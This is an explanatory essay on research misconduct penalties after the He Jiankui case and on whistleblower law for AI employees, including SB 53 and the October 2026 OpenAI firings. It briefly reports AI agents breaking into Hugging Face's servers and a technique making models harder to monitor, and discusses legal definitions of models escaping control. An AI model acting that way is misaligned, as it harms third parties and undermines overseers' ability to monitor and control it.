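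Publishers could also pool ethics approval numbers. If the same number appeared in one paper on stool samples in France and another on children in Africa, software would alert both editors. This would raise many false alarms, but someone could resolve most of them by reading the approval, which is far easier than inspecting a hospital.

In the Shanghai case, though, an editor in London who checked for approval would have found nothing wrong, because the committee had approved the trial. The fault was in how the committee reached its decision, which the editor could hardly have discovered from a certificate.

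## Penalties for rule-breakers and for those who knew

The most an editor can do to a rule-breaker is retract a paper. Employers, funders, licensing authorities and courts can impose heavier penalties, but each has power over only some researchers.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The employer | People who work elsewhere or for themselves |
| Loss of a grant | The funder | Anyone who doesn't need that funder's money |
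| Debarment from public funding | A government | Researchers with private money |
| Loss of a medical licence | The licensing authority | Scientists who aren't doctors |
| Retraction | The journal | Researchers who haven't published the work |
| Criminal conviction | A court | Anyone who broke no criminal law, and usually anyone who acted abroad |

He Jiankui had no published paper to retract and no medical licence to lose, so the main penalties came from his employer and a court.

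### He Jiankui's sentence and return

The Southern University of Science and Technology announced He Jiankui's dismissal on 21 January 2019, after provincial investigators reported their findings, according to Scientific American's *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University*. On 30 December that year, a Shenzhen district court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000).

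Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that He Jiankui and two collaborators pleaded guilty. None of the three was qualified to practise as a doctor, so prosecutors could charge them with illegal medical practice. Zhang Renli received two years in prison and Qin Jinzhou a suspended sentence of 18 months. The court fined Zhang one million yuan and Qin 500,000 yuan, according to Asia Times. The verdict mentioned three edited babies, which confirmed that the second pregnancy had ended in a birth.

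He Jiankui left prison in April 2022. By November he had announced a new laboratory in Beijing to develop gene therapies for rare diseases, starting with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Hong Kong granted him a visa in February 2023, then cancelled it because officials suspected false statements in his application. That September, less than five years after his exposure, he became the first director of the genetic medicine institute at Wuchang University of Technology, a private college in Wuhan.

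He Jiankui's return to research is not in itself a failure, since he had served his sentence and a therapy that changes only a patient's own cells is not heritable. But someone has to supervise a researcher after a prison term ends. The American practice of letting offenders continue their research under supervision suits this problem better than prison does. Because investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval, a sensible condition would be for ethics committees to send approvals of his work directly to the funder and the registry.

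### What Stanford and Rice disclosed

Two American universities investigated their own professors. Stanford reviewed Matthew Porteus, William Hurlbut and Stephen Quake. According to Cohen's investigation in *Science*, the president of He Jiankui's university had written to Stanford accusing Quake of giving instructions on the experiment, the paper and the publicity.

A faculty member and an outside investigator carried out Stanford University's review. In April 2019 the university announced their conclusion that its researchers had not taken part in He Jiankui's work and had no research, financial or organisational ties to it. The reviewers also found that the researchers had expressed serious concerns and, when he went ahead anyway, had urged him to follow proper scientific practice.

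The statement names neither the professors nor the investigators, and it gives no evidence. It also describes "the Stanford researchers" as a group, although Porteus had spent half an hour arguing against the plan, while Quake had congratulated He Jiankui on the pregnancy. A little more is known about Quake because the New York Times obtained the letter clearing him, which said that he did not "directly participate in any way", according to Pulse Uganda's *Stanford clears professor of helping with gene edited babies experiment*.

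Stanford may have been mainly interested in its own exposure. An update to Williams's article cites a report that the university wanted to understand "what liabilities or risks" it might have. For that purpose, the main question is whether the professors took part. Stanford's statement doesn't address whether they should have warned somebody, which matters more for future cases.

Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, thought the three had done nothing wrong. Scientific American reports that he wished each had done more, but wished even more that science had a framework for doing so. Porteus and others said they had not known how to inform the authorities. No rule required them to report, so Stanford had little to punish them for.

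Universities have good reasons to keep inquiries private, since even scientists who are cleared often suffer for having been accused. But the press had already named all three professors, so an account of what each knew, when they knew it and whom they thought of telling would have done them little further harm. Other universities could have used it to advise scientists in the same position.

Rice University announced a full investigation of Michael Deem in November 2018. Greely called Deem's being last author of the manuscript strong evidence that he had participated significantly, according to STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In 'CRISPR Babies' Project*. Deem's lawyers said he "did not do human research on this project".

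Deem faced consequences before Rice had announced any findings. His planned move to City University of Hong Kong stalled, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. BioSpace's *The Other Shoe Dropped* reports that the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, a US research funder, was also said to be investigating him. He had two active federal grants, one worth $12 million over five years, but nobody knew whether either had supported the embryo experiment.

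Rice had given no public update on the investigation by January 2020, according to The Rice Thresher's *Rice Ph.D graduate known as 'CRISPR Baby' scientist sentenced to three years* (2020). Deem left that summer and later worked for a venture capital firm. The results are still unknown, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigation had anything to do with his departure.

The Chinese inquiry was hardly more open. The provincial investigators did not give their names. He Jiankui's university said it wanted an independent committee of international experts, but none had investigated by the time Cohen wrote in August 2019. Authorities can publish more, as Shanghai did when its findings on the girl's death in 2025 included dates, sums of money and the penalty for each person. Publishing such details also helps to deter others, because people can only be deterred by penalties they know about.

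### Martin Cline and the reach of a funder

An American case from 1980 shows how a funder can punish work done abroad. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried to treat two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, by putting a working gene into cells from their bone marrow. One patient was in Israel and the other in Italy. UCLA's institutional review board had not approved the treatments, which also broke US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines.

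Newspapers reported the treatments that October. Cline had to resign as head of his department. He also lost all his federal research funding, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, though other accounts mention only several grants.

The NIH had no authority over hospitals in Israel or Italy, but it could still penalize Cline because he depended on American grants. A funder can enforce its rules wherever a researcher works, as long as the researcher wants its money. American funders therefore have some power over scientists like He Jiankui's American confidants, but none over He Jiankui himself. To make full use of this power, a funder could require grant holders to follow its rules on human subjects in all their research, wherever they do it and whoever pays.

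Cline went ahead with the experiment even though he could lose his grants. He defended it by saying he knew of nobody else in the country with quite the same skills.

### When a penalty deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a gamble that people take when it pays. In the simplest version, a penalty deters a rule-breaker when

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that someone catches and punishes the rule-breaker, F is the size of the penalty and G is the expected gain.

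Suppose a forbidden experiment is worth 100 to a researcher and the penalty is 500. The break-even chance of punishment is 20%, because 0.2 × 500 = 100. At 10%, the expected penalty is only 50, so the researcher still gains on average. At 30%, it is 150, which is more than the experiment is worth. Doubling the penalty would lower the break-even chance to 10%.

This assumes that the researcher keeps the gain after punishment. If exposure also wipes out the gain, the break-even point falls to one in six, or about 17%. Delay raises the break-even point. For a researcher who keeps the gain and discounts the future by 5% a year, a penalty of 500 that comes ten years later is equivalent to about 307 today, so it deters only if the chance of punishment is above about 33%.

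For faked data, the chance of punishment may be far lower than any of these figures. The 2008 survey of American scientists implied that universities sent the federal government only about one investigation report for every hundred possible cases. Even if every report had led to a penalty, the penalty would have had to be about a hundred times the gain to deter faking. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because universities can punish people without sending a report.

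In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and found much more consistent evidence for the deterrent effect of certain punishment than of severe punishment. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded Jewish institutions around the clock, and the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 75%. In Florida, David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending fell by only about 2% when young people turned 18, although adult courts punished them much more harshly.

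Scientists probably plan further ahead than car thieves and have more to lose, so the severity of a penalty may matter more to them. Still, a funder would probably deter more researchers by routinely writing to ethics committees to confirm approvals than by doubling the length of its bans.

The formula is least useful for a researcher who plans to announce the result. He Jiankui had hired a publicist and recorded videos, so he expected the world to find out. The chance of detection, p, was already close to 100%, and any penalty larger than the gain should have stopped him. But he doesn't seem to have expected a penalty. His ethics application predicted a great achievement and compared it to IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize, and he could get that kind of recognition only if people knew what he had done.

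The decision of a researcher like this depends on how likely they think the world is to condemn the work. With the same numbers as before, and no reward if the work is condemned, they would go ahead if they put that chance below one in six. More inspections would not change their estimate, but a clear law might. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a specific crime in China, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases, which makes it harder to imagine the authorities praising the work.

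Early detection is still valuable when it doesn't deter, because someone can stop the experiment.

### Should silence carry a penalty?

Nobody seems to have formally punished any of He Jiankui's confidants for staying silent. A university or professional society could make it an offence to conceal direct evidence of an experiment that the field clearly prohibits. This would encourage witnesses to report early, but also give those who had hesitated a reason to hide what they knew.

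Suppose reporting harms a witness by 2 units, mostly through damaged relationships, and the penalty for concealment is 10 units. There is a 30% chance that somebody will later discover what the witness knew, so the expected penalty for staying silent is 3 units. A witness who reports late admits to having concealed the evidence, and so incurs both the harm of reporting and the full penalty, a total of 12 units.

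| When the witness decides | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2 | 3 |
| Six months later | 12 | 3 |
| Six months later, with the penalty waived | 2 | 3 |

A witness who decides at once does better to report, but one who has waited six months does much better to stay silent. A heavier penalty gives the late witness even more reason to stay silent. If the penalty were 20, the witness would lose 22 by reporting late and 6 by staying silent.

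Many people in He Jiankui's circle could have come forward late. Under such a rule, anyone who ignored his April 2018 email for a few weeks would have had good reason to delete it, even though a report in May might still have prevented the second pregnancy.

Waiving the penalty for people who come forward would solve this problem, but the waiver should end once an investigator or reporter has contacted the witness. Without that limit, a witness could wait until exposure seemed likely and report just in time.

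It could also favour whoever reports first, as competition authorities do with cartels. In the volunteer's dilemma, each witness hopes that someone else will report. If only the first report earned a full waiver, each witness would have a reason to report before the others. Later witnesses should still get a reduced penalty, because investigators need others to confirm the first account.

People who helped with the experiment know the most about it and risk the most by reporting it. A prosecutor could offer a much lighter sentence to a laboratory member who reports before the next embryo transfer, and refuse that deal to whoever led the work. Otherwise, an embryologist whose report could prevent a pregnancy has the same reason to keep quiet as the person who planned the experiment.

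Punishing the 2018 confidants now would be unfair, since nobody had given them a clear duty to report. It would also discourage them from explaining what happened. Hurlbut told Cohen that "everyone ran for the exits" and that people would do better to admit openly what they knew and did. Universities could encourage such admissions by promising not to discipline confidants who had no part in an experiment, in return for a full account that the university may publish.

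## Laws and government channels for AI employees who report dangers

Many AI employees aren't legally protected if they report a danger, so it would be unfair to punish them for staying silent. American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct by their employer, but a company can release a dangerous AI model without breaking the law.

### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employers. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that federal protections for private-sector workers usually cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most AI safety warnings fall outside them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government.

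Many leading AI companies are based in California, where the general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements also discourage AI employees from going to the federal government, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

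Other dangerous industries closed this gap years ago. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, reports that federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries protect employees and contractors who report a safety hazard, whether or not it breaks a rule.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, defined by the computing power they use to train a model, and puts extra duties on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. Employees are among the few people who can tell the government when those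 claims are false.

The whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The company has violated SB 53's other rules, such as the duty to publish a safety framework.

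Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

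The threshold depends on how bad an incident could be, not on the expected harm. If one model has a 10% chance of seriously injuring 200 people in an incident of a listed kind, and another is certain to injure 20, the expected number of injuries is 20 for both, but only the first could count as a catastrophic risk. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however large it is.

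Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law doesn't protect employees who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

The general California law now protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. An engineer who isn't on the safety team can tell the government if they think the company has misled the public about its catastrophic risks or broken its own published safety framework. This protection may be more useful than the one for reporting dangers, because more people qualify and it is easier to show that a company skipped a promised test than to show that a disaster could kill more than 50 people.

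Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee who reported monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. American universities owe less to a scientist who reports misconduct. But LawAI warns that companies could often work out who sent a report, especially if only a few people may use the channel, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

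Employees may use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly and still have no protection from retaliation if the company discovered their name.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They have to show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision, such as a dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order, so the employee can get help before the harm becomes permanent. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees.

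The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. Even the smallest company that counts as large earns that in about ten minutes, so an employee's lawsuit is a much bigger threat.

### How late amendments narrowed the law

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Winshell reports that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this protection to employees responsible for managing critical safety risks. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

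Leaving out contractors is a serious weakness because AI companies often hire them to find a model's faults by attacking it before its release. The term "covered employee" is also vague, and employees who can't tell whether the law covers them have good reason to keep quiet. LawAI thinks a court could read the term to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks.

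Some criticism of SB 53 goes too far. The law protects a covered employee who warns of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, although Winshell's comparison of laws marks it as giving no protection before harm occurs. It also requires reasonable cause, not proof, although Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Still, few engineers could say with confidence whether a new kind of failure would hurt 30 people or 300, and the high threshold may discourage many of them from reporting.

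It is not clear who asked for the amendments. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Winshell he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and leaked trade secrets.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. According to KPMG, the governor and legislators negotiated amendments to align many of its provisions with California's. For whistleblowers, though, New York relies on its existing labour law, which is broader. It covers contractors as well as employees, and protects anyone who reasonably believes that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI says such a danger can include significant harm to a single person.

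Unlike California's law, New York's normally requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and to give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before they go to a public body. The law makes exceptions, including when the danger is imminent and serious.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI law (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's. It covers the same narrow group of employees and uses the same threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, but adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient of reports.

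The Illinois section matters less than it seems to, because the state already had a broader law. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a government agency, supervisor, principal officer or board member about conduct by their employer that they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Illinois is therefore an exception to the rule that state laws protect only reports of illegality, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only one. For employees with safety duties, the new AI section mainly adds an anonymous internal channel and a yearly or posted notice of their rights.

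Two details of the Illinois text could cause trouble. A new sentence in the general Whistleblower Act protects employees who disclose violations of the AI law but doesn't say who must receive the disclosure, so read literally, it could protect someone who went to a journalist. The AI law also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but the exemption refers to reports under Section 30, while the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. This is probably a drafting mistake, and other exemptions may keep the reports private, but someone deciding whether to report a former boss would want it fixed.

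### The European Union

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for insiders to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. People can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. The office can still send them questions through the tool, so it has the main advantage of a confidential channel and most of the privacy of an anonymous one.

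The EU whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, so its protections, including the reversed burden of proof, now extend to AI workers. LawAI notes that they also cover family members. It considers California's lack of a similar rule a real deterrent to reporting, because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

The directive protects reports of breaches rather than of danger as such, but it leaves a smaller gap than American law because the AI Act makes more dangers count as breaches. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or safety on a large scale. The directive also treats conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it.

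European law gives much less protection to an engineer in San Francisco. They could send a report to the AI Office, but if their employer then dismissed them, an American court would probably apply American law.

### The federal proposals

Congress could protect AI workers in every state. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with five senators from both parties, would protect people who report either of the following, as well as security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI:

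- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The bill covers current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, whatever its computing power or revenue. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. They could win back their job and receive double back pay. Companies could not use a contract to take away these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

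The standard comes from the law for government employees, so courts have experience with it. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists a letter of support from 22 organisations, including Encode AI. Encode AI's support for the broad federal bill suggests that it defended the narrower California law partly because of what could pass there.

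The bill has made little progress. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, shows no action since the bill was referred to a committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried to get nearly identical protections passed faster by filing them as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley's original text already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment strengthened the bill by adding them.

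A filed amendment is not yet part of the bill, and it may never get a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments to the same defence bill that the Senate ordered "to lie on the table". By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the defence bill by its Senate number, which suggests that it was not yet law.

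The Great American AI Act, a wide-ranging bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues praise it only "to an extent" and call the danger standard the defining feature of Grassley's bill, so it is unclear whether the draft would protect reports of dangers that break no law. The draft also competes with many other proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills. There is no sign that any of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026.

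In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. If a court struck down SB 53, employees in California would lose their only state protection for reporting AI dangers that break no law. Employees in New York and Illinois would probably keep their protection, because it comes from general employment law rather than an AI law.

### An engineer with a lawful but dangerous model

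Suppose an engineer at a large AI company is working on a model that will answer patients' questions about their medicines. In tests, it sometimes tells people to double their dose of a common heart drug. The engineer expects about 20 people to suffer serious harm before anyone notices the fault. Managers have seen the results and plan to release the model next week anyway. The engineer is not on the safety team, and no American law forbids the release.

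| Law | Would it protect the engineer's report? | Who could receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and general law | No | Nobody |
| New York, general law | Yes | A supervisor, then a public body |
| Illinois, general law | Yes | A government agency, supervisor, principal officer or board member |
| EU directive | Only if the engineer reasonably believes the release breaches EU law | The company, a national authority or the AI Office |
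| Grassley's bill or the defence amendment, if passed | Yes | A regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or someone in charge at the company |
| Great American AI Act, if passed | Unclear | Unclear |

In California, the engineer meets none of SB 53's conditions for protection. They are not responsible for critical safety risks, too few people are in danger, and bad medical advice is not one of the listed kinds of incident. The general law doesn't protect them either, because the company has broken no law. Neither law would stop the company from dismissing the engineer just for warning their own manager.

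An engineer in New York or Illinois with the same evidence would be much safer. In New York, the engineer should normally tell a supervisor first, but the exception for imminent danger might apply because patients would be at risk next week. In Illinois, the engineer could go straight to a state agency. Neither engineer would need to estimate whether there would be more than 50 victims.

The European result is uncertain because 20 injuries may be too few to count as a systemic risk. The engineer might do better to argue that the release breaches EU rules on product safety or consumer protection, which the whistleblower directive also covers. Under Grassley's bill, the managers' decision to go ahead would help the engineer, because the bill protects reports that a company has failed to respond to a danger. The engineer would have a weaker case if they had postponed the release to fix the fault.

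So an engineer's legal protection for reporting a danger depends heavily on where they work. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard among the three states. That may happen with safety frameworks, which a company can write once and use everywhere, but an engineer in San Francisco can't sue under New York's employment law just because the company also has an office in New York.

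Even when the law protects an employee's report, there may be no one with the power to stop the release. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An official could still call the company or warn the public, which might delay the release.

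### The case against broad protection

Companies worry most about their trade secrets. An AI company's training methods can be worth billions of dollars, and almost any detailed safety report will describe some of them. Gandhi defended the narrowing of SB 53 partly for this reason, arguing that if the law protected more people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies.

Limiting who can receive reports answers much of this objection, since laws that protect reports to managers and government agencies don't protect telling competitors or posting secrets online. Federal law already shields people from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reported a danger that broke no law could therefore be protected from dismissal but still be sued over trade secrets.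 Grassley's bill doesn't mention such lawsuits. Congress could add a sentence extending the shield to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

Security is a harder problem because a report might explain how to get past a model's safeguards or where the company's defences are weak, and a hostile government could learn a lot from a careless recipient. Grassley's bill would let employees send such details to any of 535 members of Congress, few of whom have staff trained to handle them. California doesn't require anonymity or confidentiality for reports to its attorney general. Lawmakers could address this by naming one agency with secure systems and technical staff to receive reports, and telling employees to describe the danger first and share sensitive details only when asked.

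Broad protection would also bring in weak claims. Some employees will mistake an ordinary disagreement about product quality for a public danger. Others may expect to lose their jobs and file a report to make dismissal harder. This tactic could work quite well under SB 53, because a dismissal soon after a report helps to show that the two are connected, and the company then has to meet a demanding standard of proof.

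A belief standard filters out some of these claims. The engineer in the example could point to test results, a particular drug and a release date, while someone who only felt that the company was moving too fast could not. Companies can also defend themselves against tactical reports by keeping good records of poor performance before any report is made. This takes work, and they will probably keep a few bad employees longer than they would like.

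The main evidence that these drawbacks are tolerable comes from industries where the law already protects employees who report dangers that aren't illegal. Aircraft makers and railways have these protections even though they also have trade secrets, security risks and disgruntled employees. The comparison is imperfect because aviation has a specialist regulator that can tell a real safety problem from a complaint driven by a grudge. LawAI recommends that California's attorney general and emergency services office build similar expertise, which they would need before they could sort AI reports as well.

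## How reporting works inside AI companies, compared with biomedicine

The AI employees best known for raising safety concerns took them to the press, the public or their own company's leaders, not to a state attorney general. The first of them acted before any state had a whistleblower law for AI, and faced contracts that could have kept them quiet for life.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

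Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle very powerful AI responsibly. His exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. He refused to sign, and according to Sayidali and colleagues this put at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned.

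He kept the equity because the terms became public. The news site Vox reported them in May 2024, and within days OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and began releasing former employees from the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause.

It is unclear whether Kokotajlo could have won in court. If OpenAI had presented the equity as pay without mentioning the condition, taking it back might have been a breach of contract. California also restricts such clauses in exit agreements, but mainly to protect people who discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. Calling a company reckless probably doesn't qualify.

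An agreement like this is more effective than a threat against one person because everyone who leaves receives it. Suppose 20 people leave a company knowing of the same danger, and each has a 10% chance of speaking publicly. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is about 12% (0.9²⁰). If the agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 1%, the chance that all 20 stay silent rises to about 82% (0.99²⁰). Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could easily have taken former employees' silence to mean they had no complaints.

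### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away earned equity.
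- They would give staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise these concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to tolerate some leaks. European law already offers similar protection to people who go to the press after the proper channels have failed.

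CASMI, a research centre on the safety of machine intelligence at Northwestern University, called the letter's focus baffling in a published commentary and argued that the signatories should have warned people about real dangers instead of complaining about a piece of paper they had signed. This is partly fair, since a letter that names no particular model or failure gives a regulator nothing to check. But the signatories were asking for somewhere to send evidence such as confidential test results, which they could hardly have described in an open letter without breaking the agreements they were complaining about.

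Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) places the letter in a cycle familiar from other technology companies. Executives support a safety team at first, then lose interest and let its funding shrink. Some of its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and declares that its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's superalignment team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company broke it up a few weeks before the letter, after both of the team's leaders left.

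OpenAI replied that staff already had an anonymous hotline and that a new Safety and Security Committee included board members. The following month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's permission before reporting to the government and to give up any reward for reporting. If that was true, the agreements obstructed reporting to the government as well as to the press.

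### Two disputed dismissals before October 2026

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. The blogger thezvi summarises Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8* and stresses that it is only one side. Aschenbrenner says he had written a memo criticising the company's security and refused to sign a staff letter calling on the board to resign. He says the leak OpenAI cited as its reason was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI has said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

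In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider could not establish whether the firing was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues see the case as part of a pattern, but concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation.

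### The White House accord and the October dismissals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models. The companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from everyone doing this work and make sure the problems they find get fixed.

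The accord could help bad news reach the board, but it is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Mascellino's summary mentions no protection for employees who tell the outside evaluator things their managers would rather keep quiet.

Two days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident that July, in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

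OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled or how.

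The three deny wrongdoing. They set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that they were not the source of a September press report about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. Each also gave an account of their own case:

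| | What the employee says OpenAI gave as the reason | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; told verbally, with no details | "Talking to METR was my job", and the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems monitorable, told his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
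| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

These accounts may be incomplete, since all three come from people defending their reputations. OpenAI also says that each of them broke its policies more than once. But its statements leave unclear whether work with outside evaluators contributed to the firings. Forlini reports that the company did not link the firings to its communication with METR. Yet NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

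Both sides could be right about some of the facts. Korbak may have told METR more than a written policy allowed, while following the practice that his colleagues and managers had accepted for months. The main issue would then be whether OpenAI warned staff before it began enforcing the policy strictly. The letter makes roughly this complaint when it says that conduct considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next.

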